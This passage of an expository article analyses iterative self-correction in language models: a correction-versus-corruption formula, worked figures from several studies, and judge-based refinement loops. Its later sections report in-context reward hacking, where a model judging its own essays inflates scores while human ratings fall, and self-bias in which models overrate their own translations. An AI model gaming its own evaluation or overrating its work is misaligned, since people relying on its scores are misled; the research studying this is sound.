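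### From two rates to a limit

Suppose that a share $p$ of the answers are right before a round of revision. The round corrupts a share $\gamma$ of them, which leaves $p(1-\gamma)$ still right. It also corrects a share $c$ of the $1-p$ that were wrong. Accuracy after the round is the sum of the two:

$$p' = p(1-\gamma) + (1-p)c$$

Accuracy stops changing when a round corrupts as many answers as it corrects, so that $p\gamma = (1-p)c$. Solving for $p$ gives the fixed point:

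$$p^* = \frac{c}{c+\gamma}$$

Rearranging the first equation gives $p' = c + (1-c-\gamma)p$. The fixed point satisfies the same equation with $p^*$ on both sides, and subtracting one from the other leaves $p' - p^* = (1-c-\gamma)(p - p^*)$. Each round therefore multiplies the gap by the same factor, and after $t$ rounds, starting from an accuracy of $p_0$,

$$p_t = p^* + (1-c-\gamma)^t\,(p_0 - p^*)$$

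If the correction rate is 30% and the corruption rate is 10%, the fixed point is 75% accuracy, and each round multiplies the remaining gap to it by 0.6. A loop that starts at 50% accuracy rises toward the fixed point, reaching 60%, 66% and 69.6% over three rounds. A loop that starts at 90% falls toward it, to 84%, 80.4% and 78.2%.

Individual answers keep changing even after accuracy has settled. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 75%, each round at the same rates corrects an average of 7.5 wrong answers and corrupts an average of 7.5 right ones. The answer to a single question can therefore go from right to wrong and back again, however long the loop has been running.

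The factor is negative when the two rates add up to more than 100%, which means that a wrong answer is more likely to become right than a right answer is to stay right. Accuracy then crosses the fixed point with each round of correction. In the extreme case, a model that reverses every answer to a set of yes-or-no questions has both rates at 100%, and its accuracy alternates between $p$ and $1-p$ forever.

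### Why strong models have little to gain

A round raises accuracy only if it corrects more answers than it corrupts. That requires $(1-p)c > p\gamma$, or

$$\frac{c}{\gamma} > \frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is true exactly when $p$ is below $p^*$. The right-hand side is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. At 75% accuracy the ratio is 3, so the correction rate has to be more than 3 times the corruption rate, and at 95% it has to be more than 19 times. The table applies one revision procedure, with a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 2%, to models of different strength.

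| Accuracy before revision | Right answers per wrong answer | Correction rate needed to break even | Change after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2% | +14.0 points |
| 75% | 3 | 6% | +6.0 points |
| 90% | 9 | 18% | +1.2 points |
| 95% | 19 | 38% | −0.4 points |
| 99% | 99 | Impossible (198%) | −1.7 points |

The correction and corruption rates are the same in every row, but as accuracy rises, the procedure has fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. Its fixed point is 93.75%, so it lowers the accuracy of any model that starts above that. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) points out that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above one in 19, or about 5.3%, because fixing every error would add only 5 percentage points.

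A strong model may also be worse at correcting the few errors it makes. Li (2025), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, found a correction rate of 16.7% for a stronger model and 26.8% for a weaker one, and called this the accuracy-correction paradox. This may be because the stronger model avoids the easy mistakes, so those that remain are harder to fix.

Each rate depends on both the checker and the repairer, because the loop tries to repair only the answers it flags. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, study loops in which both checking and repair are unreliable, and warn that repair can damage plans that were already correct. Suppose a checker flags 60% of wrong answers and half of the repairs to them succeed, giving a correction rate of 30%. If the checker also flags 5% of right answers, and repair spoils 40% of those, the corruption rate is 2%, as in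 the table. Halving the false alarms would raise the fixed point from 93.75% to 96.8%, while raising the success rate of repairs from 50% to 60% would raise it only to 94.7%. For a model that is usually right, reducing false alarms can therefore raise the fixed point more than improving repairs.

### Two examples from published counts

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* compared first and revised answers from 29 open-weight models and reports the counts needed to calculate both rates. Two of its results on the 1,319 school math problems in the GSM8K test set show opposite outcomes.

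| | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 1,220 (92.5%) | 230 (17.4%) |
| Corrected | 27 of 99 ($c$ = 27.3%) | 381 of 1,089 ($c$ = 35.0%) |
| Corrupted | 31 of 1,220 ($\gamma$ = 2.5%) | 44 of 230 ($\gamma$ = 19.1%) |
| Right after one revision | 1,216 (92.2%) | 567 (43.0%) |
| Fixed point $p^*$ | 91.5% | 64.6% |
| Factor $1-c-\gamma$ | 0.70 | 0.46 |

Phi's accuracy fell while Llama's rose by 25.5 points, even though Phi's revisions were much less likely to make a right answer wrong. Phi's accuracy fell because it started with about 12.3 right answers for every wrong one, while its correction rate was only 10.7 times its corruption rate. This put it above its fixed point, so with more rounds at the same rates its accuracy would fall slowly toward 91.5%. Llama started far below its own fixed point, and at constant rates its accuracy would rise to 54.7% after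 a second round and 60.1% after a third.

The Phi result is inconclusive. A fair coin tossed 58 times would split at least as unevenly as 31 to 27 about 70% of the time. Because so few answers changed, the fixed point could plausibly lie anywhere from about 87% to 94.5%, which includes the starting accuracy. Phi's revisions clearly did little good, but it is uncertain whether they did harm.

Llama's result has a different problem, because the model is much better at these questions than 17% suggests. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the 8-billion-parameter model scores 84.5% on GSM8K when the prompt includes eight worked examples and the model reasons step by step. A Meta employee confirmed in a Hugging Face discussion, *GSM8K Evaluation Result*, that this score is for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the version used in the example.

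The low start probably reflects the test protocol. Most models in the study without special training in reasoning also scored far lower than expected. Llama-3.1-70B started at 35.5%, compared with 95.1% in Meta's paper, and Qwen2.5-72B started at 40.9%. Models trained to reason at length mostly did much better, and Phi-4-reasoning reached 95.5%. One of the weaker starters, OLMo-3-7B, received its questions as raw text, without the chat format such models normally use, and had only 256 tokens for its answer. A worked solution can easily run longer than that, and the scoring counted an answer with no readable final number as wrong. Protocols varied between models, so these settings may not explain Llama's score.

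If many of Llama's first answers were wrong for reasons like these, its correction rate partly measures how often a second request produced a usable answer, not just how often the model found a mistake in its reasoning. The gain is real under that protocol, but it is weak evidence about a model that starts at 84.5%. The same two rates would reduce that model's accuracy to 73.8% in one round, though the rates would probably differ because a better first prompt would leave a different set of errors.

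Phi's counts have a similar limitation. In 650 of the first attempts and 546 of the revisions, its reasoning was cut off at 1,024 tokens, and the program then prompted the model for a final number.

The Llama run also shows how an acceptance rule affects the limit. A gate trained to predict harmful revisions let through 369 of the 381 corrections and only 24 of the 44 corruptions. It raised accuracy after one round only from 43.0% to 43.6%, but it cut the corruption rate from 19.1% to 10.4%, which raises the fixed point from 65% to 76%. The gate could therefore matter much more in a long loop, if it kept working as well on later drafts.

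### Testing the predicted curve

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the formula most directly in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They derived the same curve, calling $1-\gamma$ the confidence level and $c$ the critique score. They measured both rates in a single round of revision, used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and then ran the five rounds to check the predictions.

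The eight models included GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen-Max and five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The eight datasets covered mathematics, programming, instruction following and several kinds of question answering. Each revision prompt just repeated the question along with the model's latest answer. For open-ended answers, Yang and colleagues estimated the rates by sampling repeatedly and counting how often right and wrong answers changed. For multiple-choice questions, they fed each possible answer back to the model and read off the probability it then gave the right option.

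The predicted and measured curves were close in the cases the paper reports. The experiments covered only some of the 64 possible pairs of model and dataset because of the cost, and the fit was judged by plotting the two curves together. The first round is a weak test, since it largely reproduces the measurements used for the prediction. The evidence comes from rounds two to five, where the formula could have failed and apparently did not. The formula applies to a loop that asks again without writing a critique, so a procedure like Self-Refine could behave differently.

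Yang and colleagues call the fixed point an "upper bound", which is misleading. Accuracy that starts below the fixed point can't rise past it if the factor is positive, but accuracy can also start above it and fall. Two of their experiments show this. In one, they set Llama3-8B's starting accuracy to 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% by choosing which answers it would revise. If the model had produced no right answer to a question, they supplied the official one, and if it had produced no wrong answer, they cut a right one short. Accuracy ended up at the same level from every start, so it fell when it started at 100%.

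In the other experiment, Llama3-8B revised its answers to GSM8K in response to the prompt "Are you sure?". The prompt made the model abandon correct answers, which lowered the fixed point below the starting accuracy, so accuracy fell towards it round by round.

Yang and colleagues overstate their result when they write that their theory "almost announces the death of intrinsic self-correction" because revision cannot take a model past the bound. The fixed point depends on the prompt as well as on the model and the questions, and they themselves suggest trying several prompts and choosing the one with the highest fixed point. A prompt that improves one rate can worsen the other, which makes the choice difficult. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2025), the same group's earlier paper that introduced the two measures, reports this trade-off in experiments with different prompts and worked examples.

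The formula also explains why experiments with oracle labels look so successful. An oracle label protects right answers from revision, so the corruption rate is zero and accuracy after $t$ rounds is $1-(1-c)^t(1-p_0)$. This approaches 100% for any correction rate above zero. A program that picks at random among four options has an initial accuracy and a correction rate of 25%, so it reaches 96% accuracy after ten rounds. Yang and colleagues confirmed the rapid rise in an experiment with Llama3-8B. This rise is evidence that repeated attempts help when an external source identifies the right answer, even if the attempts are random.

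### What before-and-after accuracies can reveal

Many studies report only the accuracy before and after revision, which is not enough to calculate either rate. Reitich shows what can still be inferred from the totals, using a result from Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4's score on 200 GSM8K questions fell from 191 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction.

The difference means the round corrupted eight more answers than it corrected. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so the round corrected between 0 and 9 answers and corrupted between 8 and 17. The correction rate could be anything from 0% to 100%.

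Those possibilities fit the published totals but lead to very different predictions. With no corrections and eight corruptions, the corruption rate is 4.2% and the fixed point is zero, so accuracy would fall in every later round, to about 88% after the second. With nine corrections and 17 corruptions, the fixed point is about 92%, and nearly all of the drop in accuracy would happen in the first round.

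Sometimes researchers can infer the missing information from the rules of the experiment. In another version of their experiment, Huang and colleagues used oracle labels, and the score rose from 191 to 195. The round could not make a right answer wrong, so it must have corrected exactly four answers. Otherwise, researchers need to record whether each answer was right before and after every step, as Reitich recommends.

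Reitich's experiments show that the two rates are not fixed properties of a model. In one experiment, a model solved 500 arithmetic problems alone and then again after reading another model's worked solutions. When Llama 3.2 read Mistral's solutions, it corrected 32 of 81 wrong answers but corrupted 114 of 419 right ones, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of 327 wrong answers and corrupted 10 of 173 right ones, raising its accuracy from 34.6% to 85.2%.

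Extra material in the prompt can change the rates even when the reviser stays the same. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 short programs that already passed their tests. The model broke 28 when the prompt contained only the task and its own program, and 100 when the prompt also contained material written by Mistral. The experiment included no failing programs, so it did not test whether the extra material helps fix them.

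### A threshold for deciding whether to revise

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, 2026) turns the break-even condition into a practical rule that a model should revise only when the ratio of the two rates exceeds $p/(1-p)$. The paper describes self-correction in terms of control engineering, where a controller such as a thermostat adjusts a system such as a heated room. In self-correction, the same language model is both the controller and the system. The paper treats the corruption rate as a safety margin and the prompt as an easy way to redesign the controller.

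They tested seven models on GSM8K, on the harder mathematics problems in MATH, and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. Only three did not lose accuracy. OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini did not change. The other four, including GPT-5, got worse. The three that did not lose accuracy had corruption rates below about 0.5%, with Claude's at about 0.2%, and the other four had rates above that threshold.

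The 0.5% boundary is a pattern in these results and does not follow from the formula. A model with a corruption rate of 0.5% needs a correction rate of only 1.5% to break even at 75% accuracy, but 9.5% at 95% accuracy. A model can also gain with a much higher corruption rate, as Llama-3.1-8B did at 19%. Anyone deciding whether to revise should therefore use the full condition, with both rates and the starting accuracy, and treat 0.5% as a rough guide for strong models.

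Liu and Meng then changed the prompt so that the model had to verify its answer before revising it. GPT-4o-mini's corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. A corruption rate of 2% can cause a loss of at most 2 points in one round, so the original loss must have built up over several rounds. The new prompt made little difference to models that already had very low corruption rates. The comparison keeps the model the same and changes the prompt, so it is good evidence that corruption caused the loss.

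The gain of 0.2 points also shows a limit of the formula. With no corruption, the predicted fixed point is 100% however small the correction rate is, but accuracy can approach it extremely slowly. At a correction rate of 1%, halving the number of wrong answers takes 69 rounds. Liu and Meng conclude that prompts can prevent harm, but that real gains require a higher correction rate, which probably has to come from training.

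A prompt can reduce corruption to zero by stopping revision. OLMo-3-7B had 533 correct GSM8K answers before and after its revision round, with no corrections and no corruptions. The prompt told it to keep its answer unless it found a definite contradiction, and the program also kept the old answer when the reply contained no clear decision. With both rates at zero, $p^*$ is 0/0 and therefore undefined, and every accuracy is a fixed point.

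Liu and Meng also tried adaptive self-consistency, a method for deciding when to stop. It halted the harmful revisions, but asking the model how confident it was reduced accuracy by 3.8 points.

### Where the model breaks

The formula uses one correction rate for all questions, although some errors are much easier to fix than others. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 wrong. In each round, it has a 60% chance of fixing each of 25 of these errors, but it can never fix the other 25. It also never changes a right answer to a wrong one. The first round corrects 15 of the 50 errors, a rate of 30%. Only 10 of the remaining 35 are fixable, so the second round corrects 6, or 17%. The third corrects about 8%. The model is no worse at revising, but the measured rate falls because unfixable errors make up a growing share of those that remain. Using the first round's figures, the two-rate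 formula predicts that accuracy will eventually reach 100%, when it can never exceed 75%.

Real tasks seem to differ in this way. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, which studies repeated repair of programs by GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, reports that recovery depends overwhelmingly on the task. Reitich measured the effect of changing the mixture of tasks, using arithmetic problems with five levels of nested operations. With the original mixture, a single pair of rates predicted, to within about 0.8 points, Mistral's accuracy after it read Llama's solutions. When a test set contained only one level, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced it to 3.8. Ordinary problems are harder to group this way. For example, the length of a GSM8K question was nearly useless for predicting the rates.

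In their derivation, Yang and colleagues avoid part of this difficulty by first giving each question its own pair of rates and its own limit. They then replace these with averages over the dataset and assume the averages are constant. The example of the fixable errors shows how this extra assumption can fail even if every question obeys the formula.

A separate problem arises when the model can see its earlier answers. The formula is a Markov model: it assumes that the chance of being right after a round depends only on whether the answer was right just before it. Yang and colleagues fed back only the latest answer, and *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?*, an earlier version of Liu and Meng's paper, defines its loop the same way. Self-Refine keeps earlier drafts in its prompt, so the model can return to a right answer that turned wrong two rounds ago. A wrong answer with that history may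 be easier to correct than one that has been wrong from the start.

Dropping the history from the prompt doesn't guarantee that the assumption holds, because two wrong answers can differ in how close they are to being right. Reitich tested the assumption with a two-step chain. Mistral answered a problem, answered it again after reading Llama 3.2's solution, and passed its answer to Qwen 2.5 for checking and repair. If only the latest result mattered, combining the rates from the two steps would reproduce the overall change from Mistral's first answer to Qwen's last. The combined rates were close to the observed ones on average, but for one group of problems a probability was off by 13 percentage points.

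Rates can also change between rounds for other reasons, such as a growing prompt. Yang and colleagues found both rates nearly constant for Llama3-8B, while *When Does LLM Self-Correction Help?* uses separate rates for each round. The single-round equation remains exact if it uses that round's rates, but the fixed point then moves. Suppose a loop starts at 50% accuracy with a correction rate of 30% and a corruption rate of 10%, and reaches 60% after one round. If the correction rate then drops to 10%, the fixed point falls from 75% to 50%, and accuracy falls to 58% in the second round. A loop that passes the break-even test in its first round can therefore fail it in the next.

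## Rating studies on writing and other open-ended tasks

The two-rate formula applies only where an answer is right or wrong. Most writing has no answer key, so researchers have people or language models rate successive drafts. Users often ask for revision; *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that about 10% of the 159,134 user messages in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, requested some form of refinement.

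A rating is a proxy score for the quality that someone wants. In many loops the model that writes the text also rates it, so the rating can rise because the text improves or because the model starts giving higher ratings to text of the same quality.

### Self-Refine's results

In 2023, Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine on seven tasks with three main models, GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, and allowed up to four rounds. These were the results for GPT-4:

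| Task | First draft | After Self-Refine | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue replies | 25.4 | 74.6 | Share of comparisons won |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | 3.8 | 36.2 | Share of comparisons won |
| Acronyms | 30.4 | 56.0 | Share of comparisons won |
| Code readability | 27.4 | 56.2 | Share of variables with suitable names, according to GPT-4 |
| Code speed | 27.3 | 36.0 | Share of programs made faster |
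| Sentences with 20 to 30 required words | 15.0 | 45.0 | Coverage of the required words |
| School mathematics | 92.9 | 93.1 | Share of right answers |

The dialogue scores of 25.4 and 74.6 come from a single comparison between the unrefined and refined replies, so they don't show that a score nearly tripled. Each of the three models has a pair of scores that adds up to 100. Equally good replies would have scored 50 each, so the refined replies scored 24.6 points above an even result. The paper reports the 49.2-point gap between the two scores as the improvement.

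The scores for mathematics, code speed and required words don't depend on taste. The preference scores apparently come from GPT-4, which would mean it was judging its own replies. Madaan and colleagues also compared outputs themselves, using 150 examples for each of three tasks, without knowing which method had produced each one. They preferred the refined version to the first by 75% to 21% for sentiment reversals, 48% to 20% for dialogue replies and 45% to 12% for acronyms, and had no preference in the rest.

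Excluding ties, the refined dialogue replies won 71% of the human comparisons, close to GPT-4's figure. The human ratings therefore support the claim that refinement helped on average, although about one reply in five got worse. However, the raters had designed the method and may have judged replies by the same criteria used in its prompts.

The critiques accounted for only part of the gain. In the acronym task, GPT-3.5 scored 41.6 on its first drafts and 48.0 when it revised them without feedback. Generic feedback raised the score to 54.0, and specific feedback to 56.4. Feedback mattered much less in this task than in the sentiment-reversal task.

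Madaan and colleagues also checked whether the gain came only from generating more text. They had ChatGPT write four independent first drafts, and human raters preferred the refined output to all four. This is good evidence that revision helped more than a few extra attempts would have. But four rounds of refinement take nine model calls, so the loop could use more than twice as much computation as the four drafts.

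Most of the improvement came early. Averaged over the three models, the code-speed score rose from 22.0 to 27.0 after one revision, then to 27.9 after the second and 28.8 after the third. Gains on the required-words task also shrank with each revision. The sentiment results are harder to interpret because the reported starting scores differ. The round-by-round scores rise from 33.9 to 36.8, a gain of about 3 points, but the first drafts in the main results average only 8.0 across the same models, which would make the gain about 29 points.

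Later work found a similar pattern. *GIER* (2025), a test of another refinement method, ran five rounds on SciFact, a set of scientific claims to check against evidence. Recall of the relevant evidence rose by 8.3%, 5.4% and 1.7% in the first three rounds and by 0.1% in the fourth, then fell by 0.9% in the fifth. Further revision can also make answers worse. In an illustrative run from *Refine-n-Judge* (2025), a loop without an acceptance rule produced increasingly wordy answers, and the ninth answer beat the sixth in only 40% of comparisons.

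### A better first prompt

The required-words task produced one of Self-Refine's largest gains, but Huang and colleagues objected that the comparison was unfair. The prompt for the first draft didn't clearly tell the model to use every word on the list. The feedback prompt then asked it to find the missing words, so the model had a fuller description of the task when revising than when drafting.

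Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT, and added an instruction to write a paragraph that "includes \*ALL\* of the above concepts".

| First prompt | One call | After self-correction, seven calls |
|---|---|---|
| Original, as Madaan and colleagues reported | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Original, repeated by Huang and colleagues | 53.0 | 61.1 |
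| With the added instruction | 81.8 | 75.1 |

A single call with the better prompt beat seven calls with the original one. Adding self-correction to the better prompt lowered its score by 6.7 points, so the revisions must have removed more of the required words than they added. For this task at least, self-correction was mostly making up for an instruction missing from the original prompt.

The same objection could apply whenever the feedback prompt contains a criterion missing from the first prompt, such as that code should be fast or a reply engaging. Huang and colleagues ran the test on only one of the seven tasks, so their result doesn't show that the other gains would disappear. They also accept that self-correction may help in areas like style and safety, where a model can judge its own output more accurately than it can judge its reasoning. Someone who already knows what they want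 should still put it in the first prompt before running a refinement loop.

### RefineBench

RefineBench uses checklists instead of overall preferences. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including essay questions from South Korean universities, law questions from the California bar exam and advanced mathematics. About a third are mathematical. Each problem has a checklist averaging about ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether an essay identifies the central phenomenon in a passage. For most problems, language models drafted the checklist from a reference answer and the researchers revised it. Six experts with doctorates reviewed 854 of the checklist questions and considered 96% of them appropriate.

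GPT-4.1 marks each answer against its checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. An answer that improves from six items out of ten to eight still fails, so the pass rate can miss partial improvements.

Lee and colleagues tested 34 models over five turns, counting the first answer as turn one. In self-refinement, the model decides whether to revise and what to change. In guided refinement, the model receives a list of the checklist items its last answer failed.

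| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 21.8% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Without guidance, no model gained more than 2.6 points overall, and many got slightly worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points, a net improvement of 18 problems out of 1,000. Results varied by field, and Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law. The models also chose poorly when to stop, typically ending the loop after three or four turns, when most of their answers still failed. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length before answering, produced 69.7% fewer reasoning tokens in later turns and mostly confirmed what it had already written.

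Lee and colleagues tested whether models struggle to locate faults or to repair them by giving two models the whole checklist without marking which items had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 70.7% on the next turn and reached 75.8% by the fifth. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 4.7% to 48.2%. When models were shown only half of the items, they fixed most of those but kept missing the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can refine but often don't know what to fix. An error analysis of Self-Refine is consistent with this. In 35 failed revisions of code and mathematics, the critique put the error in the wrong place in 33% of cases and proposed an unsuitable fix in 61%, while the model mishandled a good critique in only 6%.

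The first prompt didn't include the checklist, so the revision again had information that the draft lacked. This could also explain at least some of the improvement with checklists. Because most checklists came from a reference answer, some items may also reveal part of the solution. Comparing the revision with a first answer written with the checklist in the prompt would show how much of the gain requires revision. The guided results have a further problem, because the feedback and the final score come from the same checklist and marker. They are evidence that models can carry out specific requests, much as experiments with oracle labels show that models can use a known answer.

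The self-refinement result doesn't have this problem and is the more informative of the two for someone who asks a model to "make this better". But the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

### The essay experiment

Unlike RefineBench's marker, which plays no part in self-refinement, the judge in a loop like Self-Refine gives comments and scores that shape the next draft. The model could therefore improve its score without improving the text. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* by comparing such a judge with human readers.

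Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. They used separate prompts to make the same language model act as judge and author. In each round, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style. It also gave an overall score and written advice. The author then rewrote the essay using the advice and the scores. Five rounds produced a chain of six versions, counting the original. The researchers ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, using four settings for how much history each role received, which gave 92 chains per model.

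Three people graded each essay using the same rubric the model used. The 23 graders were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and they had passed a trial round on essays of known quality. No grader saw more than one version from the same chain, so they could not reward an essay for being a revision. Pan and colleagues also used an "offline judge", the same language model without the loop's history, whose scores did not affect later drafts.

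With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose well above the human scores and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The human scores for depth, details and style stopped improving after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

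Pan and colleagues call this in-context reward hacking. Reward hacking normally refers to a model learning during training to get a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, but here it happens without any training. It also differs from the winner's curse, because the loop always kept the latest essay instead of selecting the one with the highest mark. More generally, a model that reflects repeatedly on its rewards can come to exploit flaws in how they are calculated.

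The offline judge is the most useful control in the experiment. Its scores stayed close to the human ones, although it was the same model and read the same essays. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge the later drafts about as people did, but stopped doing so when it had the history of the loop in its context. Blind spots that author and judge share because they are the same model, one of the paper's explanations, can't account for the inflated scores without some contribution from the history, since the offline judge would have had the same blind spots.

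The author and the judge each received either one or three earlier rounds of history, giving four arrangements. The judge's scores differed from the human scores by a statistically significant amount only when both roles received the same number of rounds, and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. Giving the judge more history does not explain this pattern by itself, because a judge with three rounds showed no clear inflation when the author had only one. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads the two roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

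This explanation is plausible but uncertain. Each arrangement had only 23 essays per model, and a gap that isn't statistically significant may still be real. The same model also played both roles throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a different judge would have prevented the problem.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. The scores it gave in the loop were still higher than the human scores, but the human scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Its revisions may have improved the essays, though by less than its own scores indicated. The experiment tested only two models, so it can't establish that stronger models are generally less prone to reward hacking.

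### Self-bias

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own output as a loop continues. They use two statistics. If a model gives text $i$ a score of $\hat\theta_i$ and its true quality is $\theta_i$, the error is $x_i = \hat\theta_i - \theta_i$. The bias is the average error:

$$\text{Bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model overrates nine translations by 1 point each and underrates a tenth by 9 points. Its bias is zero, even though it overrates almost everything. The second statistic, distance skewness, detects this by comparing the errors with their mirror image around zero:

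$$\text{dSkew} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}|x_i - x_j|}{\sum_{i,j}|x_i + x_j|}$$

The skewness is 0 when the errors are symmetrical around zero, as with +5 and −5, and 1 when every error is the same nonzero number. Two errors of +8 and +12 have a skewness of 0.9. The ten translations have a skewness of 0.44.

Xu and colleagues tested six models on translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo, and smaller sets of models on the required-words task and mathematics. Translation scores run from 0 for a perfect text down to −25, with each minor error losing 1 point and each major error losing 5. The researchers mostly measured true quality with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference version. As a check, a graduate student graded 50 Yoruba translations per model before revision and after ten rounds.

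| Model | Bias before revision | Bias after ten rounds | Skewness before | Skewness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.1 | 14.6 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Gemini | 9.6 | 17.6 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.6 | 21.9 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations, so the extra bias came from rising self-assigned scores. One original sentence described mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes", which reverses the change. Both the human grade and GPT-4's own were −11. After two revisions, the translation still described rats that had developed diabetes, and the human grade was still −11, but GPT-4 now gave it a perfect 0.

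Models sometimes improved despite self-bias. On the required-words task, the share of GPT-3.5's outputs that included every required word rose from about 2% to about 20% by the fifth round, though the model's own estimate of that share rose much faster. This fits RefineBench's results, since a missing word is much easier to identify than a subtle fault in a translation.

Part of the growth in bias comes from how the loop selected revisions. It accepted a revision only if the model gave it a better score, so the winner's curse would have inflated the accepted scores even if the model had no preference for its own work. This effect can be large. In another of the paper's experiments, LLaMA2-7B revised nothing and only picked the best of several translations by its own score, and its bias rose from 8.8 with one candidate to 20.9 with 32. The essay experiment had no such selection and still found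 inflated scores, so it is stronger evidence that the loop itself changes a judge's standards.

Models may also prefer their own output because it is better. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 11 models compare their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. Among mathematics problems that only one of the two models had answered correctly, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was right about 97% of the time when it preferred its own answer. But when its answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. A refinement loop depends on these cases, because a critic is only useful when the draft has errors. Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict made this mistake less common. Their experiment didn't involve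 revision, so it doesn't show how the preference changes over several rounds.

### Evidence from newer models

The essay experiment raised the possibility that earlier scores influence a judge. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany et al., 2026) tested this directly by having eight newer models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and an earlier score, which the researchers had picked at random from below the passing mark of 4.

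Seven of the eight models then gave lower scores on average, although the texts hadn't changed. GPT-4.1's average fell by 0.41 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 14 percentage points. For Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the drops were 0.71 points and 22 percentage points. On one text chosen for closer study, GPT-4.1's score changed by about the same amount whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. The effect may therefore come mainly from the presence of the extra information, which included more than the score. On another text, an instruction to ignore that information didn't reduce the drop.

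The shift is in the opposite direction from the one in the essay experiment, because the earlier scores were always low. This shift could lead a loop to reject a draft that has become good enough. Kapetanovic and colleagues didn't test high earlier scores, so their results don't show that anchoring caused the inflation under GPT-3.5. They do show that a loop's history can shift the scores of several much newer judges. The simplest precaution is to leave that history out of the judge's prompt.

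Self-preference also persists in some newer models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) had eight models rank medical conversations, including their own. As a group, they ranked their own conversations higher than outside judges did, for both two-turn and eight-turn conversations. Claude Opus, however, scored its own conversations lower than the outside judges did.

Refinement loops on open-ended tasks continue to produce rising scores that are hard to interpret. In *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models* (2026), five editor models gave stories higher scores after each round of revision, but the improvement slowed as some stories approached 100% within two or three rounds. The researchers considered self-preference and concluded from reading examples that a detailed rubric had reduced it. The scale can't measure further improvement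 in a story that already has full marks.

*Recipes for Creativity* (Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand, 2026) tested a program that generated recipes for a baking competition, kept those with the best scores, and used them as examples for new ones. Repeated search raised the score used inside the loop from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5, while a separate creativity score from four models, used outside the loop, stayed at about 4.1. This shows that a loop can steadily improve on its own criterion with almost no effect on a related quality that someone might care about more. It isn't a clear case of reward hacking, because the two scores used different criteria.

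The most recent results are more favourable. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote, graded and revised projects over three rounds. GPT-6 Sol's projects started at an average of 89% and gained 4 points. When all seven grading models marked its final projects, the average was 92%, so the loop's scores don't seem much inflated in this case. Projects that GPT-6 Sol graded rose by 14 points on average, and only two of its 21 runs ended below their first score. Part of the overall rise came from rules that gave some projects zero for a single disqualifying fault, so fixing that fault could raise the score sharply. All the graders were models, so it is unclear whether people would have seen the same improvement.

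### What raters can detect

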